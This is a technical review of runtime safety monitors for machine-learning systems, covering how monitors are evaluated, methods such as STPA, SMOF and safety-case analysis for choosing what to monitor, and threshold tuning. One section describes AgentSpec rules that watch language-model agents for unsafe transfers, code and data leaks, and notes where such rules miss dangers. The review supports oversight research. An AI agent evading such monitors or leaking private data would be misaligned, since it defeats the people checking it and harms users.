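Their argument changes how designers should judge monitors more than how they should build them, since a monitor still has only inputs, activations and outputs to work with. The one change they suggest in construction is to record normal activations only from training images that the network gets right. On a monitor that checks the range of activations, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

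A wrong answer may also be harmless. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, note that over-cautious medical monitors tire out staff and endanger patients with needless alarms, and that switching off a learned component is a poor response when no person is there to take over. They recommend monitoring the system's safety properties directly.

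Sharifi and colleagues do this for an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. Their safety measure is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres minus 5, so a value of zero or more counts as a violation. The monitor forecasts this measure from its recent values, the network's outputs and conditions such as cloud cover, then acts on the pessimistic end of the forecast. A network error that leaves the aircraft near the centreline therefore need not cause an alarm. But the forecast requires past values of the safety measure, which satellite positioning can supply for the aircraft but which are unavailable for a pedestrian the car has not detected.

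### Three measures of a monitor's value

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed judging a monitor by its consequences. They give each prediction a safety score and a mission score, which estimate its effect on safety and on the system's task. They then calculate three averages over a test set:

- **Safety gain** is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
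- **Residual hazard** is the safety score that perfect perception would earn minus the safety score with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the mission score without the monitor minus the mission score with it.

Suppose a network labels 100 images and gets 10 wrong. Its monitor raises an alarm on 6 of the errors and on 9 of the 90 correct answers. In the simplest scoring, the safety score is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The average safety score is 0.90 without the monitor, 0.96 with it and 1.00 with perfect perception. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09.

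This scoring treats all errors as equally dangerous. Suppose that only 2 of the 10 errors hide a pedestrian in the car's path and that the monitor misses both. If the safety score counts only those two, the safety gain is 0 and the residual hazard is 0.02, even though the monitor catches 60% of all errors.

A similar gap appeared when Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians. In 53 runs, they added smoke, sun flare, noise and other effects to the camera images. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast was low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

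| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percentage points. Driving time fell so much because a single alarm ended the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of frames, the car would stop after about 15 of the 220 frames on average. A real car could start again after a false alarm, so the simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time, but the per-frame figures barely show it.

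A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked emergency landing sites that a network had proposed for a drone. It caught 80% of the unsafe sites, but it removed only about a third of the hazard when the researchers scored where the drone would actually come down. When the monitor rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had no other and had to open its parachute wherever it was.

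*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses the three measures to evaluate a monitor made of fuzzy rules, which apply to a situation by degrees. The rules link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to the reliability of an object-detection network. The paper compares this monitor with others on recorded driving images, first for all missed objects and then only for dangerous errors, meaning missed cars in the area ahead.

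| Monitor | Safety gain, all errors | Availability cost, all errors | Safety gain, dangerous errors | Availability cost, dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.0000 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues claim that their fuzzy rules increase safety more than existing monitors do, but the rules had the lowest safety gain in both tests. On dangerous errors they scored zero, which a monitor that never raised an alarm would have matched without any false alarms. The researchers argue that little gain was possible because they tested the monitor only in conditions where the network was supposed to be reliable. That is plausible for dangerous errors, which affected about 0.5% of images, but it does not explain the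 result when all errors are counted, since these affected about 40%.

The fuzzy rules do have the advantage that people can read them. They identified the network as unreliable on certain dark, low-contrast city streets at night, and engineers can exclude such conditions from the system's permitted use.

### Writing properties with reference images

Some requirements, such as "the gripper is holding the object", are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express in numbers. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues introduced *Embedding Temporal Logic*, which lets an engineer specify such a condition with reference images (*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, 2026). A trained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and tends to give similar scenes similar embeddings. The condition holds when the embedding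 of the current camera image is within a threshold distance ε of the embedding of the nearest reference image. Engineers can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until", as in signal temporal logic.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the property requires the object to stay ungrasped. Four successive camera images are at distances 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the nearest reference image, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The robustness of the condition, defined as ε minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to about −0.02. The monitor reports a violation at the fourth image, where the robot has grasped the object.

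Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitors' output with the true state of each system using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. A perfect score is 1. In a simple simulated navigation task, the monitors scored 0.80 to 0.85. On three simulated robot-arm tasks they averaged 0.82, against 0.79 for the best existing method, but scored only 0.59 on sorting blocks. On recordings of real robots they scored 0.81, and they identified the correct order of steps in four of five recordings. A vision-language model that answered questions about the same images scored 0.39, but it was a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

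The engineer has to choose reference images, an encoder, a distance measure and a threshold instead of defining "holding" in terms of positions and forces. The method also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in activations. If the encoder gives similar embeddings to a held object and one that merely touches the gripper, no threshold can separate them. The monitor got the order wrong in one recording, where the encoder gave similar embeddings to different steps.

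### Changing the property without retraining

An engineer could also train a network to estimate a property's robustness directly from images, but each new property would then need a new network and new accuracy tests. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, avoid this by training one network to estimate the robustness of a fixed dictionary of basic conditions, such as "the clearance in front stayed above its limit for the last four steps". The dictionary has 70 conditions, one for each combination of seven quantities, five time windows, and either "always" or "eventually".

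Engineers can join these conditions with "and" and "or" in any combination. Each operator returns one of the robustness values it joins, so neither can increase the error. If each estimate is at most 1 too high, any combination is also at most 1 too high. For example, if the network estimates a robustness of 1.5 for the clearance in front and 0.9 for the clearance on the left, subtracting the possible error of 1 leaves 0.5 and −0.1. The monitor can confirm that the front is clear, but not that the front and left are both clear. The researchers use recorded data to estimate the possible error once for the whole dictionary.

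They also built a version that estimates only the seven current values and keeps a record of them. It works for any time window up to a maximum length, but its error margin grows with the window because the worst error in a longer record tends to be larger. At a simulated crossroads, front clearance over a 16-step window was always sufficient. The dictionary monitor confirmed this 87% of the time and the record-keeping monitor 60%.

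Results were weaker on harder conditions from Waymo's driving data. One condition held 62% of the time, but the dictionary monitor confirmed it only 33% of the time, and 9% of those confirmations were wrong. Three difficult conditions joined with "and" held 34% of the time, and the monitor confirmed the combination 2.6% of the time. These figures are for a guarantee that covers a randomly chosen moment. With a guarantee that covered every moment of a drive, the monitor was more conservative and never confirmed that combination.

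The images in both tests were small overhead views, and those from Waymo were drawings made from recorded vehicle positions. The tests therefore do not show whether the method would detect a pedestrian whom an ordinary camera network misses. The dictionary also limits which rules an engineer can add, because a new rule about cyclists requires a new network if the dictionary contains nothing about them.

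### Rules for language-model agents

Software can read the commands of a language-model agent directly, which makes simple rules practical. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, a rule has three parts: a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but there is also a new employee called Bob. A suitable rule would be:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
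- **Condition:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Response:** ask the user to approve the transfer.

AgentSpec, in effect a post-shield, can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model re-examine its plan.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs from agents that write code, and prevented every breach of traffic law in eight driving scenarios. They also stopped a simulated household robot from doing any of the dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%. The checks took milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk they tested, so the results show that the rule language can express known dangers but don't show whether its users will anticipate new ones.

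The rules for code also raised false alarms. The researchers inspected the 333 programs the rules flagged and judged 58 harmless. One rule looked for a way of loading stored data that can run hidden commands. All 24 programs it flagged were harmless because the data they loaded was safe.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. For the household robot, 96% of the actions o1's rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions. The driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to find out which dangers their rules miss.

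### From a written policy to a condition

In AgentSpec, the code that evaluates a condition is separate from the rule. For a rule that stops a robot from pouring water on a laptop, the code is a list of objects that the robot may pour water on, such as houseplants. The list is easy to write because whether an object is a laptop doesn't depend on who owns it or why the robot is pouring.

The rule "Do not share private data" is much harder to check. AgentSpec's examples include a condition called "contains sensitive information", illustrated with passwords, but don't define what counts as sensitive. A program can search an email for card numbers because they have a known format, but "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" has no such format and may be far more private.

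Whether a message breaks the policy also depends on who receives it and why. The sentence about chemotherapy may be appropriate in a message to the patient's doctor but a serious breach in one to her employer. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs information from outside the message about who the recipient is, what that person may see and perhaps what the patient agreed to.

"Share" is difficult too. An agent can reveal data by sending an email, uploading a file or putting the data in a web address that it visits. It can also paraphrase the data or spread it over several messages, each harmless alone. To catch all of these, a monitor would have to track where information came from and where it goes. AgentSpec's check for untrusted websites examines only the program's text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing the flow of data would make the check more accurate.

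An engineer could settle for a narrower rule that requires the user's approval before an email leaves the company if it contains a card number or an attachment marked confidential. A program can check this exactly, but the rule would let the sentence about chemotherapy through. It would also interrupt an employee sending a confidential contract to the client who signed it. If such interruptions are common, users may start approving requests without reading them.

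The alternative is to have a language model judge whether a message breaks the policy. It can take account of meaning and context, but it is a learned component, so it adds its own false alarms and missed alarms to the monitor. Engineers can calibrate its alarm threshold on labelled examples, but someone must first label them by deciding, case by case, what counts as private and who may see it.

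## Is there a method for choosing what to monitor?

Every monitor and shield described so far began with a property that somebody had already chosen. Many researchers say that engineers have languages and tools for checking a given property, but no accepted procedure for deciding which properties of a system are worth checking.

Several published methods derive properties to monitor from a description of a system, so it is false that no method exists. A weaker claim is that no method is both general and validated, meaning that nobody has shown that following one produces better monitors, across many kinds of system, than an expert working without it. Whether that is true depends on how much of the choice of properties those methods determine.

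### Evidence for the gap

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) observe in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* that most frameworks for monitoring physical systems concentrate on how to monitor. The frameworks' developers work on expressive languages and on extracting data from a running system, and assume that an earlier safety analysis has established what to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) add in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often monitor whatever information is available or rely on their own judgement. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) wrote in *SMOF* that the specification of safety rules for monitors had hardly been explored. All three papers propose a method, so the researchers had some reason to stress the gap.

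Interviews give more independent evidence. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five of them reported trouble defining metrics for runtime checks. One, who develops and tests automated driving functions, did not know which score would ensure that a classification was correct. A functional safety manager said that everyone calls confidence important, then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?"

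The interviews also suggest why it is hard to choose what to monitor. Engineers usually decide what to check in a conventional component by studying how it fails and how the failure spreads. But four interviewees said they could see only a learned component's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details.

The study covered ten people, chosen for variety, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Two of the ten were academics, although both had worked on machine learning in industry. The study also concerns monitors for learned components, where finding a measurable property is especially hard. The practitioners' trouble could mean that no suitable method exists, or only that the methods have not reached them.

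A recent robot monitor shows how far verification can go without touching the choice of numbers. In Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, the monitor guards a robot that shares a workspace with people. It takes four thresholds: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. From these and the current measurements it assigns one of four risk levels, and each level has its own response:

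| Risk level | What can cause it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No threshold crossed | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. The proofs show that the monitor continues at full speed only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always picks the mildest response its policy allows. This rules out a class of programming errors.

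The theorems hold for any choice of thresholds, even absurd ones. If an installer sets the warning distance to 2 centimetres and the stopping distance to 1, the monitor classifies a person 5 centimetres from a moving arm as safe and lets the arm continue. Rashid therefore leaves the thresholds to be validated at each installation. The monitor has so far run only on seven invented situations, not on a physical robot.

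The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) describes specification as a persistent bottleneck, because testing, proof and monitoring all need a property to start from. Safety requirements are rarely written as formulas and are instead scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and the unwritten expectations of experts. "Maintain a safe distance", for example, has a precise meaning only after someone specifies the context and the assumptions about the environment.

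### One hazard taken through STPA

Hazard analysis is the obvious place to look for properties, since it is a structured search for the ways in which a system can cause harm. One widely used form is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action in the diagram, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

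- The controller does not give the command when it is needed.
- It gives the command when it should not.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

The last two steps are to find scenarios that could cause each unsafe action and to write requirements that prevent them.

Gautham and colleagues extend this process to produce monitors, using a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. When the braking controller acts, it sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle. The table traces one hazard from the loss to the formula, which is translated here from the event calculus used by Gautham and colleagues into signal temporal logic. The last column lists the numbers that the analysis does not specify.

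| Step | Result | Number left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies or suffers injury in a collision | None |
| Hazard | The car is too close to the object ahead | The safe distance |
| System constraint | The car must always keep a safe distance from that object | The same distance |
| Unsafe control action | The braking controller brakes but sends the wrong status | None |
| Scenario | The speed controller receives "not braking" and keeps the throttle open | None |
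| Component constraint | The status must change when braking begins | The permitted delay |
| Monitoring property | always (deceleration > D_safe → status ≠ 0) | D_safe |

STPA is useful here because an engineer who started from "avoid collisions" would probably monitor distance and might never consider a status signal between two controllers. The fault originates in the braking controller, so the analysis also indicates where to put the monitor.

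But D_safe still has no value, and choosing one depends on what "deceleration" means. If it means the braking controller's own command, D_safe has to be lower than the weakest automatic braking, or the monitor will miss faults during gentle braking. If it means the car's measured deceleration, a driver who brakes hard will trigger a false alarm, because the car slows sharply while the automatic system correctly reports that it is inactive. Raising D_safe would avoid some of these alarms but miss more faults. No value would reliably separate driver braking from faults, so the formula would need another condition.

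A second formula covers a related scenario, in which the status signal arrives late. It requires the time between two successive messages on the car's internal network to be less than T_safe, which is also left unspecified. An engineer could calculate at least a rough limit. The simulation treats 2.4 metres as the minimum safe distance, and a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers that in just under 0.1 seconds, so a delay of that length could use up the entire distance. Gautham and colleagues do not make this calculation or explain where the 2.4 metres comes from.

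The monitors were tested by injecting faults into the simulation. In one test, a faulty status signal made the car brake and accelerate at the same time, and it came within 1.9 metres of the object ahead. The monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The other two monitors detected nothing, because the speed controller and the network they were checking were working correctly. In another test, extra messages on the network delayed the distance and speed readings. The network monitor raised the first alarm, and a monitor at the braking controller detected the effects later.

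These results support the placement of the monitors, but they do not test whether the analysis found all the important hazards, because the researchers injected faults that the analysis had already identified. Gautham and colleagues use the simulations to refine the constraints and can choose numbers at that step, but the paper gives no rule for choosing them.

Few others have combined STPA with runtime monitors for systems with learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems. All 31 produced safety requirements. Four also produced test cases and four produced new system designs, but only one used STPA with runtime monitors. The search was not exhaustive, since it depended on particular words in titles and abstracts. Gautham and colleagues cite two other works that used STPA, both on monitors for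 insulin pumps.

Qi and colleagues found that most of the analyses also covered only the system in operation and treated a learned component as a single box. If a network misses pedestrians at night because its training data contained few night scenes, a diagram of the operating car will not show the cause. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation, training and the network's individual layers to the control diagram. This gives analysts more places to look for causes, but it still produces requirements rather than conditions that a monitor can evaluate.

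### From a robot's tasks to safety rules

LAAS-CNRS, a French research laboratory, has developed a more complete method for robots, called the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF). It starts with a hazard analysis and ends with rules for when and how a monitor should intervene. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes its use on a robot from the company Sterela that drives along airport runways at night to measure the brightness of the lights.

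The analysts first drew diagrams of the robot's tasks, which included 24 conditions and 47 messages between the robot and its operator. They then combined each element with a list of guide words such as "no" and "other than". For instance, combining "load map" with "other than" means that the operator loads the wrong map, which might lead the robot to plan a route through a prohibited area. This produced 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of them and judged that 97 had harmful effects, which they grouped into ten hazards.

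Only four of the ten hazards were suitable for a monitor. Operating rules dealt with five others, such as a runway still open to planes, and the robot's mechanical design dealt with debris falling on the runway. The analysts wrote invariants for the four suitable hazards. Three were easy to state: the robot must not go too fast, enter a prohibited zone or hit an obstacle.

The fourth hazard was that nobody could clear the runway quickly if a plane had to make an emergency landing. The robot was first meant to drive itself away, but a monitor could not guarantee this without trustworthy navigation, sensors, motors and battery, and the battery's charge could not be measured precisely. The analysts therefore changed the plan so that the operator would fetch the robot. To do this, the operator has to know where the robot is, because it works far away and in the dark. The robot regularly transmits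 its location, and the analysts assumed that this data was correct, so the operator could lose track of the robot only if the radio link failed. The invariant became "the robot must not move if communication is not operational".

The analysts got from a blocked runway to a radio link by redesigning the emergency procedure and deciding which equipment to trust, not by following a guide word. Masson acknowledges that no method exists for this step, which people have to do manually using their expertise. According to *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), the hazard analysis itself is also limited, mainly by the high expertise that analysts need to formulate hazards from the tables of deviations, and they have to choose the right level of detail as well.

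SMOF automates more of the work after this point. For the speed limit, the user divides the possible speeds into three ranges: safe, within a margin below the limit, and above the limit. The user also lists the available interventions, here braking. An algorithm then searches for a strategy that keeps the robot out of forbidden states but ensures it can still get from any permitted state to any other. The second requirement excludes a monitor that keeps the robot safe by never letting it move. In this example, the algorithm finds the expected rule, which is to brake as soon as the speed enters the margin.

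The search can also show that a monitor needs another intervention. Another robot, made by Kuka, had an arm on a moving platform, and the arm must not be extended while the platform moves faster than a set speed. A monitor that could only brake could not stop the arm from extending at high speed, so it had to keep the platform slow even when the arm was folded. Adding an intervention that locks the folded arm solved the problem. Masson extended SMOF to diagnose such failures, let users relax the second requirement for tasks the robot does not need, and suggest new interventions.

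The resulting rules contain symbols instead of numbers, so the algorithm returns the same rule for a speed limit of 1 metre per second as for 10. With SMOF, the user learns that a margin is needed but has to get its width from a separate worst-case analysis. For example, if a robot can gain 1 metre per second every second and its brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the margin has to be at least 0.3 metres per second.

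SMOF has a better record of use than the STPA method. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists robots from three industrial partners: Kuka, Sterela, and Kuhn, whose robot feeds livestock. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) reports that the hazard analysis for the robot with an arm had 100 entries with some severity and led to 13 invariants. These projects show that engineers can apply the method to real designs, but not how many hazards it missed or whether another team would have written the same invariants.

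*Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a comparable method for cars. It derives safety rules from an analysis of hazards and risks, taking into account the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings when each hazard occurs.

### Working backwards from a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive monitoring requirements from it by identifying events that would make the argument false. For each claim in the safety case, engineers write down what could undermine it during operation and what evidence would reveal this. They then define a monitor, a criterion for judging its data, and a trigger.

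Their example is the pedestrian detector of an autonomous car. One claim is that the detector meets its safety requirement, which worse performance on the road than in testing would undermine. Another is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles in use, which a change of sensor or processor would undermine. Among the monitors that follow from such claims are these:

| What to monitor | Trigger |
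|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in tests by 10% |
| Camera images | Images fall outside the range covered by the tests |
| Camera calibration | More than six months since the last calibration |
| Detection software | An unapproved version is running |
| Laser scanner | The scanner stops supplying data to the detector |

This method lets engineers justify each monitor by tracing it to a claim that would otherwise go unchecked. It also covers changes that an analysis of the moving car could easily miss, such as a software update. But it can miss what the safety case leaves out. If nobody thought to claim that the detector recognises people in wheelchairs, nobody will look for evidence that it doesn't.

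Unlike Gautham and colleagues, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give some numbers, but they based them on judgement. They chose the 10% figure because the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in tests, so a slightly higher miss rate would still be acceptable but worth investigating.

The trigger needs a time window as well as that percentage. Suppose the tests found 2 missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles. The trigger is then 2.2, so 3 misses in 1,000 miles would set it off. If misses occur independently, a fleet that performs exactly as well as in the tests will have 3 or more in about a third of all 1,000-mile periods. Averaging over 135,000 miles would cut the share of periods with a false alarm to about 5%, but the fleet would have to drive that far before the average could be checked. Someone also has to find the misses, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of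 the failure unless another sensor or a later review supplies one.

Most of these monitors serve a different purpose from a shield. A monitor that detects a rising rate of missed pedestrians leads to a review of the safety case, and perhaps to a lower speed limit or the grounding of the fleet, but it does not stop a particular car from hitting someone. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the car as an illustration, and leave trials by independent engineers and tests of the monitors in operation to future work.

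### Properties drafted by language models or learned from data

Industrial requirements are mostly written in ordinary language, and turning them into formulas is slow and prone to error. Language models can do much of this translation. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a model produces a monitor from a plain English description through repeated prompting and checking. Qi and colleagues' survey includes a first attempt to use ChatGPT in STPA itself.

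Ferrando would let a language model propose properties but not approve them, as would Zheng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues recommend a workflow in which the model writes a candidate and an independent program checks it, returning any errors to the model for another attempt. Such programs can check whether a formula is well formed, whether it contradicts other formulas, and whether it agrees with recorded behaviour.

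A formula can pass all these checks and still fail to capture the requirement. For example, a model might translate "maintain a safe distance" as always (d ≥ 10), where d is the distance in metres. This formula is well formed and contradicts nothing, and cautious drivers in the recordings may well have obeyed it. But the requirement does not specify 10 metres, and the formula does not account for speed. Zheng and colleagues warn that a valid formula can misrepresent its source, omit an important exception or introduce an assumption that the physical system does not support, so they would keep human review in the process.

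Ferrando's paper sets out a vision and reports no measurements. One of the few relevant results is the test of AgentSpec described earlier, in which rules written by OpenAI's o1 missed 29% of a household robot's dangerous actions. Current models are far more capable than o1, so they would probably miss fewer. But someone would still need a standard to judge their rules by. The researchers could calculate the 29% only because they already had a list of dangerous actions.

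Language models may be more useful for widening the search for hazards than for deciding on the final formula. Going through 1,623 deviations is tedious, and a model could draft an effect and a severity for each. Reviewers would then need to be most careful with the deviations the model rated harmless, because a mistake there would remove a hazard from the analysis without anyone noticing.

Programs can also learn properties from recorded runs, without any written requirement. Masson describes a study in which a tool inferred rules for a drone, such as that it can land only if the platform is horizontal. The tool needs recordings from extensive testing, and the rules it infers describe how the system has behaved. If the drone always landed in daylight during testing, the tool might infer that it can land only in daylight. If the recordings include a dangerous habit that never led to an accident,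 the tool will treat the habit as normal. A person still has to decide which patterns matter for safety.

### What standards require

Among aviation standards, ASTM F3269-21 comes closest to prescribing a procedure for choosing what to monitor or a list of properties to check, but it leaves engineers to work out the bounds of safe behaviour and decide how to implement the monitor. As Schirmer describes it, the standard applies the Simplex idea to functions too complex to certify in the usual way, such as those based on deep neural networks, and so makes the monitor central to the safety argument.

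Older aviation guidance requires traceability, which means engineers must be able to follow every requirement from the whole aircraft down to a piece of hardware or software, and back up again through the tests. Gautham and colleagues report a similar rule in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and in ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars. Traceability can show that each monitoring property serves some requirement, but not that the list of requirements is complete or that a threshold should be 5 rather than 4.

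Regulation largely determines one property to monitor. Under SORA, the risk assessment behind the drone flights described earlier, operators have to show that the drone will stay inside an approved volume of air. The monitor therefore has to check that the drone is inside that volume, and the coordinates of the boundary come from the approved operation. Schirmer developed a tool, FencyCreator, that generates the monitor's specification for the cargo drones, although the width of their safety buffer still had to be decided separately. Few other requirements are this simple to turn into a property to monitor.

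Car makers have less guidance, at least according to the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed. Five of the ten said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing machine learning. One of them explained that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. Another objected that companies respond by relying on the monitor alone for safety, when the monitor and the learned component should provide it together.

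Two newer documents address learned components more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, so the complaints are not evidence about its guidance.

### How the methods compare

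The methods start from different materials and stop at different points.

| Method | Starts from | Delivers | Supplies numbers? | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA carried through to monitors (Gautham and colleagues) | Losses, hazards and a control diagram | Formulas, and a place for each monitor | No, the formulas contain symbols | Injected faults in one simulated braking system |
| SMOF (Masson) | Diagrams of a robot's tasks | Rules that pair warning conditions with interventions | No, margins need a separate analysis | Use on three companies' robots |
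| Hierarchy and specification tools (Schirmer) | Aviation guidance and an approved operation | Levels to cover, formal specifications and checks for errors | Only those that the operation fixes, such as a boundary | Flight tests, and errors found in existing specifications |
| Safety-case analysis (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy) | A finished safety case | Monitors, criteria and triggers | Some, by judgement | One illustrative example |
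| Drafting by language models (Ferrando; Zheng and colleagues) | Requirements in ordinary language | Candidate formulas for people and programs to check | Only those in the text, unless the model invents them | Neither paper measures accuracy |

These methods could be combined. A hazard analysis could identify the dangers, SMOF could turn the resulting invariants into rules, Schirmer's levels could help find gaps, and a safety-case analysis could add monitors for the assumptions behind all of them. No project in these sources has tried using all four together. Even if one did, people would still have to think of the hazards, find measurable conditions that represent them and choose most of the numbers.

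Engineers have several methods for organising the search for properties to monitor, and these are better than starting from whatever data the system records. No controlled comparison has yet shown that any of them leads to safer systems. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an existing STPA analysis of automatic braking, but mainly by how much of the control structure each one modelled, which does not establish whether the extra detail would prevent accidents.

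A more direct test would give several teams the same system and have some follow a method while others rely on their own judgement. The researchers could then run every team's monitors on accidents that none of the teams had seen and count the missed alarms and false alarms. The trial would also show whether teams using the same method choose similar properties to monitor. If they did not, the outcome would still depend mainly on the experts.

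## The argument that parameters must be tuned by experiment or simulation

A hazard analysis can show that a robot needs a speed margin or a car needs a limit on message delays, and still leave the numbers blank. Engineers often fill them in by trying several values on the system or in a simulator and keeping the one that works best. The argument that they have no alternative rests on four premises:

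1. A monitoring property still has free parameters after engineers have settled its form.
2. The right values depend on the machine, its surroundings, the fallback and the learned component.
3. Errors in either direction cost something, so extreme caution is not a safe default.
4. Engineers can learn the facts that determine the right values only by running the system or a model of it.

All four are partly true. The last is the weakest, because engineers can often calculate a threshold from measurements of a machine's parts rather than adjusting it until the whole system behaves well.

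### What laws and standards leave open

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that learn, lists what engineers should specify for each monitored condition, including how often the signal updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline. It also names incorrect thresholds as one way monitors fail.

A law or standard can supply some of these numbers. A speed limit of 90 km/h and the boundary of a drone's approved airspace both translate directly into formulas. But most traffic rules are vaguer. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that checks a self-driving car's planned path against Chinese traffic law and alters the path if a violation is likely. The law forbids passing a red light, except to turn right. The formula requires a car within 2 metres of the stop line or junction to slow to under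 0.5 metres per second within 3 seconds. The researchers who formalised the law added these three numbers to make it less vague.

Even when a law gives a number, that number usually states the safety requirement rather than the threshold at which the monitor should act. A monitor that enforces a limit of 90 km/h has to act a little below 90, and how far below depends on how quickly the car responds. A standards committee could set that margin and spare individual engineers the work, but it would need grounds for the number it chose. The first premise therefore holds for most properties, with exceptions such as the airspace boundary.

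### Bounds in place of knowledge

Experiments with simulated robot arms show how much the right value depends on the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied networks that move an arm according to camera images and written instructions. They saved the full state of the simulation every few steps and later restarted it from those states to find out what different responses would have achieved. They counted a state as recoverable if a response had at least an estimated 50% chance of completing the task from there.

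For one network on a set of altered tasks, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the network could recover by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a scripted recovery, in which it paused, let go of what it was holding and drew back. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely. An alarm that comes too late for one response may therefore be early enough for another, so the right threshold may depend on the fallback.

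A monitor's parameters depend less on the learned component than the premise suggests. A Simplex switching rule does not depend on how the complex controller works, so retraining that controller may change how often the monitor intervenes, but not whether it intervenes in time. Monitors that check a network's confidence or activations are an exception, because retraining can make the old threshold meaningless.

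Engineers who do not know a value can often replace it with a worst-case bound. If they don't know how well a car brakes on a road, they can assume the weakest braking they consider possible. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) does this for monitors derived from proofs. Its models include uncertain sensors and imprecise actuators, so the monitors' conditions are safe for every error within the stated bounds.

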